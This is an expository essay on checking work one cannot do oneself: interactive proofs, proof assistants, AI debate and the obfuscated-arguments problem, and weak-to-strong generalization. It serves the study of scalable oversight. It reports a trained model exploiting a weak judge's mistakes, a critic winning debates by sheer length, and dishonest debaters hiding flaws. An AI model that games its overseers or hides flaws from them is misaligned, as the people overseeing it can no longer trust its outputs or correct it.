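The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that can be solved efficiently. It lies inside NP, because a checker could ignore the proof and solve the problem itself. P ≠ NP is still an unproved conjecture. If it is true, NP also contains problems whose answers are easy to check but hard to find.

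NP guarantees short proofs only for "yes" answers. If no seating plan works, the host may have no short way to prove it. Random questions can help to check such claims, and they can also greatly reduce the work of ordinary checks.

### Checking a product without multiplying

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices A and B takes 1,000 multiplications for each of the million entries in the product, or a billion in total. Suppose an untrusted computer claims that the product is C. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check such a claim:

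1. Toss a coin 1,000 times and write the results as a column r of 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and compare the two columns.

Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes a million multiplications, so the whole check takes about three million. The columns always match if C is correct, and they differ at least half the time if it is wrong. For example, suppose one entry of C is too large by 5 and the rest are right. The check multiplies this entry by one of the coin tosses, so the columns differ by 5 if the toss is 1 and match if it is 0.

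Several errors in the same row might cancel out. But however the other tosses land, changing the toss for one wrong entry changes the total by the size of that error, so at most one of that toss's two outcomes can produce a match.

Twenty checks with fresh tosses take about 60 million multiplications, and a wrong C passes all of them with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. This bound holds however powerful the other computer is, as long as it can't predict the tosses. Mathematicians know faster ways to multiply large matrices, but for very large ones, none takes as few steps as the check.

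### Questioning a prover

A checker can verify a difference he cannot see. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man holds the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he did. If the colours differ, she is always right. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

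Computer scientists call an exchange of this kind an interactive proof. A well-known example concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one can turn it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling. Showing that they aren't seems much harder, because there are about 10^158 ways to relabel 100 dots. But the following exchange is enough:

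1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The checker relabels its dots at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph it came from.

The checker only has to pick one of the two graphs at random and scramble it by randomly relabeling its dots. If the graphs aren't isomorphic, the scrambled graph matches only one of them, and a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, the scrambled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so no prover can do better than guessing.

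The cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time checker can use this method to verify any true claim in PSPACE by questioning an untrusted prover of unlimited power. If the claim is false, no prover can convince the checker except with a tiny probability. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory no greater than a fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and seemingly much harder problems, such as deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves.

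Shamir's proof translates the claim into a statement about polynomials, expressions such as x² + 3x. Two different polynomials whose highest power is x¹⁰ have the same value for at most ten numbers, so they almost certainly differ at a number that the checker picks at random from a billion. A prover who lies about one polynomial will therefore almost certainly have to lie about a simpler one in the next round. Eventually the polynomial is so simple that the checker can calculate its value and catch the lie.

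This shows that a checker can trust answers it could not have found itself. The checker in Shamir's theorem can be confident that a player has a winning strategy in a game the checker cannot feasibly analyse. That example relies on the widely believed but unproven assumption that fast programs can't solve every problem in PSPACE unaided. The colour-blind man's case doesn't need this assumption, because he would never see the difference however long he looked.

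### Proof assistants

Shamir's prover may need an astronomical amount of time. Proof assistants such as Lean use a simpler method that already works in practice. The prover writes out a complete formal proof, and Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step, however hard the proof was to find. Users have to trust the kernel, which is small enough for experts to inspect, but not whoever wrote the proof.

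The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, which is a famous open problem. He writes that for every number N, there are primes p and q above N that differ by at most 2. This allows p and q to be the same number, which is easy to miss, so the statement only requires one prime above N. Euclid proved that there always is one. Lean would correctly accept a short proof of the statement, but that proof wouldn't solve the open problem.

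A person has to notice the mistake. This is far easier than solving the problem, but it becomes harder when a statement depends on hundreds of definitions.

### Debate

Most questions people care about have no formal statement. For these, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes letting two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

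In an example from "AI safety via debate", Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't have to think of the passport problem herself, but she does have to judge Bob's last point correctly.

To find out how much debate could achieve in theory, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program H. If H answers a question q by itself, it can solve the problems in P. If Alice may supply evidence x, the answer is yes when

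∃x H(q, x),

which means that some x makes H accept. This gives NP. If Bob may then reply with y, the answer is yes when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

which means that Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each extra round adds another "some" or "every". If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's size, debate with perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE.

Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a trillion, and Bob disputes her number. She has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and a judge checks that they add up to her total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 40 halvings a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done about 40 additions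 and one primality test, without counting the primes.

The theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly, which may take unlimited computation, and that the judge never misapplies H. With human judges, debate depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They write that only experiments can settle this for a particular setting, and they describe the complexity results as analogies. They point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never revealed.

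### Debaters with limited power

If Bob's computation is limited, he may know that Alice is wrong but be unable to find her mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that Cook's product of two 1,000-digit primes is itself prime. A fast test shows that it isn't, but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into four ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which. If he guesses, Alice splits that range and he has to guess again, so he will almost certainly lose. The judge could run the fast test in this case, but many questions have no such test.

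*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side can take exponentially many. In exchange, the debaters must write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge.

The judge doesn't have to read all of such an argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which Alice writes down every step of a computation, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with a billion steps, each combining two bits, the judge reads 33 bits, of which 30 identify the step and three are its inputs and output. The result allows both debaters unlimited computing power, so it concerns only the judge's effort.

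*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses obfuscation by having Bob estimate how likely each claim is to be true, which is easier than finding the false one. Alice then has to say which estimate is wrong and in which direction. In the example with four ranges, Bob gives each of her claims a 25 percent chance of being false. If Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, she will probably pick a true claim, for which his estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If she repeats the trick, the error falls to about 6 points in the next round and less than 2 in the one after. Her reward depends on the size of the error she identifies, so she gains very little from the trick.

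The theorem shows that an honest Alice can win if she can break the problem into stable parts she can solve. It also shows that Bob has a strategy that keeps a dishonest Alice's average reward low without using too much more computation than she does. The known upper bound on Bob's computation grows about eightfold with each claim Alice adds to a round, so she can make only a few claims at a time.

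Stability means that small errors in the parts can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority changes only if at least a quarter of those positive studies are flawed, so ρ = 4. A proof with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100. To see why, suppose exactly one step is always wrong and each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. Every step is then 99 percent reliable, but the proof always fails.

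Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters might use Lean for mathematical claims and this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The main theorem in an earlier version of their paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it. The corrected theorem's guarantee concerns average rewards, so the judge can still be wrong in a particular debate.

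### Experiments with weaker judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in experiments with 507 people, using questions about little-known developments in science and technology. In the main experiment, each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Another group questioned a single copy that defended an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. Their accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

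Debate probably helped. The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the difference of about 9 points between the groups' final scores is a better guide to the size of the effect than the 16-point rise. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that fall could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests an explanation for such differences. Weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. In three of five pairings, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge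 checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model that could solve about 67 percent of the problems. Without a critic, the trained model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent before falling. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for much longer. But the critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it won almost every debate by writing at length, which is evidence that refuting a lie isn't always easier than telling one.

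### When flaws stay hidden

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth denies that checking is generally easy. He argues that most of the things in his house, from his keyboard to his refrigerator, have flaws that he would have paid to avoid but didn't know to look for. Companies have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects the same problem when people delegate research to AI, because they won't know what to pay attention to.

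In the discussion that followed, he gave several more examples:

- A buyer wants the refrigerator that best serves his own long-term values, but can't write down what those values are.
- A product fails if any one of 100 workers makes a mistake. It fails, and a worker who built one connector can't tell whether his part was to blame.
- A biology paper reports a result. A reader can look for signs of made-up data, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to establish that the result is true.
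- A contractor delivers a large piece of code. Stating exactly what the code should do, so that a program could check it, may take as much work as writing it.

P versus NP has little bearing on these cases, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Producing something can even be easier than checking it. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, but no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

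Defenders of checking can reply that a checker doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. If the author can't prove that a program halts, the checker can reject it and ask for a simpler program. Defenders can also reply that checking should be compared with doing the job oneself. Wentworth may miss his refrigerator's flaws, but he would probably do much worse if he had to build one.

Critics can also help people who don't know where to look for flaws. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike argues that people are poor at finding bugs in a large body of code, but can confirm a bug much more easily once a model has pointed it out. Confirming the reported bugs doesn't establish that the code has no others, because a critic's failure to report more is reassuring only if the critic would have found them. The obfuscated arguments problem shows that even a capable critic may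 know that there is a flaw and be unable to find it.

Checking is easier than doing the work when a task has an exact standard and evidence that the checker can examine, as with factoring, matrix products and formal proofs. It is also easier when a flaw is easy to demonstrate once someone has found it, such as an input that crashes a program. Wentworth's objection holds when nobody can state the standard, when the necessary evidence is missing, or when no available critic can find the flaws. Software can fit both cases, since a crash is easy to demonstrate but passing every test doesn't rule out a security hole.

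But his examples don't support the claim that capability has a limit. The company that made his refrigerator is better at making refrigerators than he is, whether or not he can judge its work. Hidden flaws would matter more if the company could learn only from his judgements, as some AI systems learn from their overseers' judgements.

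## Learning from a teacher weaker than the student

Many AI systems do learn from their overseers' judgements. To train a chatbot, for example, a company asks people to compare pairs of answers, trains a second model (called a reward model) to predict which answer they will prefer, and adjusts the chatbot until the reward model scores its answers highly. This suggests an argument that overseers set a ceiling:

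1. Training makes the student agree more with the overseer's judgements.
2. A student that agrees with all of them makes exactly the overseer's mistakes.
3. Training can therefore bring the student up to the overseer's level but no higher.

Steps 1 and 2 are right, but step 3 doesn't follow. Training in practice usually doesn't reach perfect agreement, and a student that disagrees with the overseer only where she is wrong is more accurate than one that always agrees. If she judges 80 of 100 statements correctly, a student that agrees with her about those 80 and disagrees about the other 20 is right about all 100. Whether her judgements can produce such a student depends on what kind of mistakes she makes.

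The argument also concerns only how well the teacher judges work. Checking work is often easier than doing it, so a student that learned only her standards could still outperform her at the work.

### Mistakes that cancel out

Suppose three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With twenty-five independent judges who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 85 percent of the time. A student that learns to give the most common answer is therefore more accurate than any of the judges who taught it.

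The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785. It requires judges who are better than chance. If 25 judges are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only about 15 percent of the time. The judges must also make different mistakes. If 24 of them copy the other one, the majority is right only as often as that one judge.

A student can outperform even a single overseer if the overseer's mistakes are random. This answers a possible objection from a defender of the ceiling, that the overseer here is the whole panel, which could have taken a vote without any student. Suppose an apple counts as large if it weighs more than 150 grams, and a tired worker gives 30 percent of apples the wrong label, at random. A student that can weigh the apples looks for the cutoff that matches the most labels. Cutoffs of 150 and 160 grams give different answers only for apples between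 those weights. If there are 1,000 of these, about 700 are labeled "large" and 300 "small", so the 150-gram cutoff matches about 400 more labels. The student needs more apples to learn from than it would if every label were correct, but it ends up right about practically every apple, while its teacher was right about only 70 percent of them.

Suppose another worker makes no random mistakes but believes the cutoff is 160 grams. If a tenth of all apples weigh between 150 and 160 grams, she is right 90 percent of the time. Her student learns the same wrong cutoff, so it is also right 90 percent of the time. Although she makes a third as many mistakes as the tired worker, her student is worse than the tired worker's student.

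### Boosting

In 1990 the computer scientist Robert Schapire proved a stronger result about combining weak rules. Suppose that a fast learning method, given correctly labelled examples, reliably finds a yes-or-no rule that is right slightly more than half the time, say 51 percent. It must be able to do this however often each kind of example turns up. Schapire's theorem is that another fast method can then find a rule as accurate as one likes. His construction, which started the field called boosting, works as follows:

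1. Run the weak method on the examples to get rule A.
2. Select new examples so that A is right about exactly half of them, and run the method on these to get rule B.
3. Select examples on which A and B disagree, and run the method on these to get rule C.
4. Answer each question by a majority vote of A, B and C.

If each rule is wrong with probability at most e on the examples it learned from, the majority vote is wrong with probability at most 3e² − 2e³. Three independent judges who each erred with probability e would have the same error rate, but this bound doesn't require independence, because B and C learn from examples chosen to expose the weaknesses of the earlier rules. If e is 40 percent, the vote is wrong at most 35.2 percent of the time. Three such votes can be combined in the same way to lower the bound further, and after six levels it is about 0.24 percent.

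In this theorem, the learner is the weak party, and all the labels are correct. Someone with only a weak overseer can't carry out step 2, because selecting the examples requires knowing when A is wrong. Boosting shows that a combination of poor rules can be good, but it doesn't turn a poor overseer into a good one.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

Suppose 100 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a certain shadow. The shadow is harmless, but every radiologist learned from the same textbook that it is a tumour. They read the other 900 X-rays correctly. A student that learns from their labels will also call the shadow a tumour and be right 90 percent of the time. Labels from more radiologists wouldn't help, because they would all make the same mistake. If a student started out reading every X-ray correctly, training on these labels would teach it to call the shadow a tumour, and its accuracy would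 fall from 100 to 90 percent.

If two possible states of the world produce exactly the same feedback, no learner that relies on that feedback alone can tell them apart. In this example, the shadow is a tumour in one state and harmless in the other, and the radiologists give the same labels in both.

The proof also covers random feedback and learners that choose their own questions. The learner starts the same way in both states because it has no information yet. Each possible reply to its first question therefore has the same probability in both states, so its second question can't depend on the state either, and so on to the end of training. The finished agent then calls the shadow a tumour with the same probability p in both states. It is right with probability p in one state and 1 − p in the other, and these can't both be more than one half. This is the data processing inequality again,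 for feedback that contains no information about the state.

The limit holds for any learner, however large or fast. But it isn't set at the overseers' level, since a student that tossed a coin about the shadow would be right half the time, while the radiologists are always wrong about it. It also disappears if the learner has anything else to go on:

- **Other data.** Hospital records may show that patients with the shadow were healthy ten years later.
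- **Prior structure.** The student may know enough anatomy to work out that overlapping ribs cast a shadow in that place. A built-in preference for simple rules can also help, if the truth happens to be simple.
- **Tests against the world.** A biopsy gives different results in the two states. AlphaZero's training games were tests of this kind.
- **Overseers with different training.** A radiologist who used another textbook would disagree with the rest, which would at least show where to look.

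### Weak models that taught strong ones

The best-known experiments on this question date from 2023, when Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human overseer. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. Their measure of success is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

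(student − teacher) / (same model trained on correct answers − teacher).

In one experiment, AlexNet, an older image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6 percent, labeled pictures to train a stronger network. The stronger network reached 64.2 percent with those labels and 74.9 percent with correct ones. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and the stronger network's accuracy with correct labels, or about 42 percent of the gap.

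The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | more than 20 percent even with very weak teachers, and often above 50 percent for the largest students | rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
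| Chess puzzles | almost none with the weakest teachers, but up to about 40 percent or more when teacher and student were close in size | passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | about 10 percent, and almost never above 20 | first training the student to produce the conversations, without the ratings |

The reward for confidence made the biggest difference. On the language questions, it raised the share recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 percent when the weakest teacher trained the largest student. But it didn't help on every task, and it can only work if the student's answers are better than the teacher's.

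These students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, so they are counterexamples to the claim that a student can't be more accurate than its overseer. However, they didn't learn the extra skill from the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model already had most of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training on text, and that the weak labels only had to draw it out. In terms of the X-ray example, the student had other data and prior structure.

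Another of their experiments compared random and systematic mistakes. They first gave a student labels from a teacher whose answers it could reproduce exactly, because the teacher used a subset of the student's features. The student did hardly any better than the teacher. They then made labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct ones at random, and the student was much more accurate than those labels. When they added random flips to the labels of an imperfect teacher, the student performed about as well as that teacher had without the flips, because it had removed the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones.

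When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it picked up the teacher's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used a weak judge to train a model on mathematics. On the language questions, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 points of the gap, but finding that peak requires the correct answers.

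### Chess models that beat their teachers

Language models learn from such varied data that it is hard to establish exactly what their teachers knew, but chess is easier to control. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used about a billion human games from the website Lichess to train models to predict the next character in a game's written record. Each model saw only games between players rated below a cap of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. Nobody gave the models the rules or a view of the board. The records included the results of games, but training didn't reward winning.

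Each model then played 300 games against the program Stockfish at three levels of strength. The models that learned from players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. The standard rating formula implies that a player rated 1,500 would score about 95 percent against one rated 1,000. The model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 didn't exceed its teachers.

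The improvement depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move with the probability it predicts for the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator of this kind can't do better than its best teacher. If every teacher contributes equally in every position, the imitator's average score is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best teacher's. Near a temperature of 0, a model always plays the move with the highest predicted probability. This amounts to a majority vote, in which the right move wins if it is more common than any single blunder.

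By Stockfish's estimates, lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8 to about 40 percent for the model trained on the weakest players. Most of that increase came from much larger gains in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders.

The vote also works only if the players make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that the players' choices in common positions varied less as the maximum rating rose, and they think this is why the model trained on the strongest players didn't improve on them. A player rated 1,000 often knows the right idea and misses it by accident, whereas players rated 1,500 may all lack the same idea. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to confirm it. Zhang and colleagues also point out that their models only removed errors, which isn't evidence that a model could find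 solutions human experts couldn't devise.

### How far the student can get

*Transcendence* says when a student can beat its teachers but not by how much. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a guarantee about the size of the gain for tasks where the answer is a number:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

Error is the average squared distance from the truth, and misfit is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the teacher's. Suppose a student has to estimate the height of a tree from two photographs and knows that both show the same tree. The tree is 10 metres tall, but the teacher's labels are 9 and 13. The student has to give the same answer for both photographs, so it answers 11, which fits the labels best. The teacher's error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, the misfit is (4 + 4)/2 = 4, and the student's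 error is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

The theorem assumes that the student finds the best possible fit to the teacher's labels, that it can also give any blend of two answers available to it, and that the true answer is one of those available. If the photographs had shown two trees, 9 and 13 metres tall, the teacher would have been right, and the student's assumption would have made its answers less accurate than hers. If the teacher had answered 13 both times, the student would have copied her exactly, with no misfit and no guaranteed gain. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to tasks where the student sorts things into categories.

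*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a related condition for classification, that the student can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes without making others. In its example, the teacher labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only gives each word a weight can copy this rule exactly and learn nothing more. But a student that treats reviews with similar meanings alike will have trouble calling "an incredible waste of money" positive, because many similar reviews have negative labels.

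There are upper bounds on the gain too. On yes-or-no questions, a student that disagrees with its teacher 5 percent of the time can obviously be at most 5 points more accurate. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version for models that give every possible answer a probability above zero:

student's error ≥ teacher's error − C × √disagreement,

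where C is a constant. Since training reduces disagreement, training that works too well leaves little room for improvement. This is the valid part of the argument that a student can only reproduce its judge, but it applies fully only if the disagreement reaches zero.

Other bounds don't depend on how much disagreement remains. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu et al., 2025) studies simple networks in which the first layer is random and only the last layer is trained. It shows that a large student can outperform the small teacher that labels its data. But in these networks, and in a much broader class of models, the student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does. A student can't become accurate by learning from a teacher that is barely better than chance, even if the student starts with better features.

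Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, give a bound with an especially short proof:

student's error ≥ (teacher's error)².

Error is measured on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. On this scale, a teacher with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of 0.01 at best, and a teacher with an error of 0.9 can produce one with an error of 0.81 at best. In the theorem, the teacher learns perfectly from the truth but is too small to represent all of it. The student is infinitely large, starts from zero, and sees only the teacher's answers.

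To see where the square comes from, suppose the truth is a single pattern and the teacher captures 90 percent of it on average. The missing tenth contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the teacher's squared error. The total is 0.1, and the other 0.09 is noise from the teacher's small size. A student that stops training at the right moment can learn the pattern and avoid nearly all the noise, but it can't restore the missing tenth, so its error is at least 0.01, the square of the teacher's. For a truth made of several patterns, the bound follows because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average.

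Oliveira and Paquette also show that a student can achieve an error of this order in some cases. A student that never stops training ends up with exactly the teacher's error. Oliveira and Paquette prove their theorems for formulas that should approximate the errors of real random networks. They assume this approximation holds rather than proving it, though their simulations agree closely with the formulas.

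The tired worker's student did better than this bound would allow, by learning the right cutoff from a teacher who was wrong 30 percent of the time. It could do this because it had to choose a definite rule, so when 70 percent of the labels in some range were "large", it called every apple in that range large. The student in Oliveira and Paquette's theorem can't round up like this, because it learns only a fraction of each pattern in the teacher's answers. The bound therefore limits one kind of learning, and even there it allows a student to be much better than its teacher.

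The student doesn't need to be larger, either. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) considers a teacher and student that fit the same kind of linear model by the same method, without early stopping. The student outperforms the teacher exactly when the number of labels it gets from the teacher is within a certain range. With too few it learns too little, and with too many it also learns the teacher's noise. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) also proves, under certain conditions, that a deliberately limited student can filter out noise and make smaller errors than its teacher.

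A more recent experimental approach is to discard labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether its label is correct. On tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students that learned only from trusted labels matched, and sometimes exceeded, students that learned from correct answers. The gains also accumulated when each student taught the next. This is a better result than Burns and colleagues got from ordinary training, but it depends on the network still detecting wrong labels when the questions change.

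### Tasks that nobody can score

In all these experiments, researchers had the correct answers, which they needed to measure the students and often to choose the methods. Burns and colleagues checked their results against correct answers many times while developing their techniques, although they held out the largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end. An overseer couldn't make such checks on a task that nobody can score.

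They also give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, future models that learn from human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, so they may copy a human overseer more easily than the large models copied the small ones. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but nobody had trained them to predict small models. Second, the language models had probably read people's answers to similar questions, so the weak labels drew out a skill that people had already demonstrated. The AlexNet experiment is some evidence against this second worry, because the stronger network had learned from pictures without any labels.

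One way to prepare a model for very hard tasks is to train it on easier ones that overseers can score. Burns and colleagues tried this by training models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on average, and often on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, or slightly worse. Feedback on easy questions may therefore not be enough, even when all of it is correct.

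How much this matters depends on why nobody can score a task. If the answer isn't known yet, as with a forecast for 2040, events will eventually provide the feedback that the overseers can't. If no test is available at all, the identical-feedback limit applies to whatever the student learns from its overseers. The student may still be right because of what it learned elsewhere, but people couldn't tell it from a student that was confidently wrong.

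For some tasks, the overseer's opinion is the standard. If the task is to say which of two jokes Maria finds funnier at this moment, by definition nobody can do better than Maria. If the standard is what she would say on most days, a student that has seen a year of her ratings may be more accurate than she is on a bad morning. If the task is to write jokes that she finds funny, her ratings can be used to train a student that writes better ones than she does.
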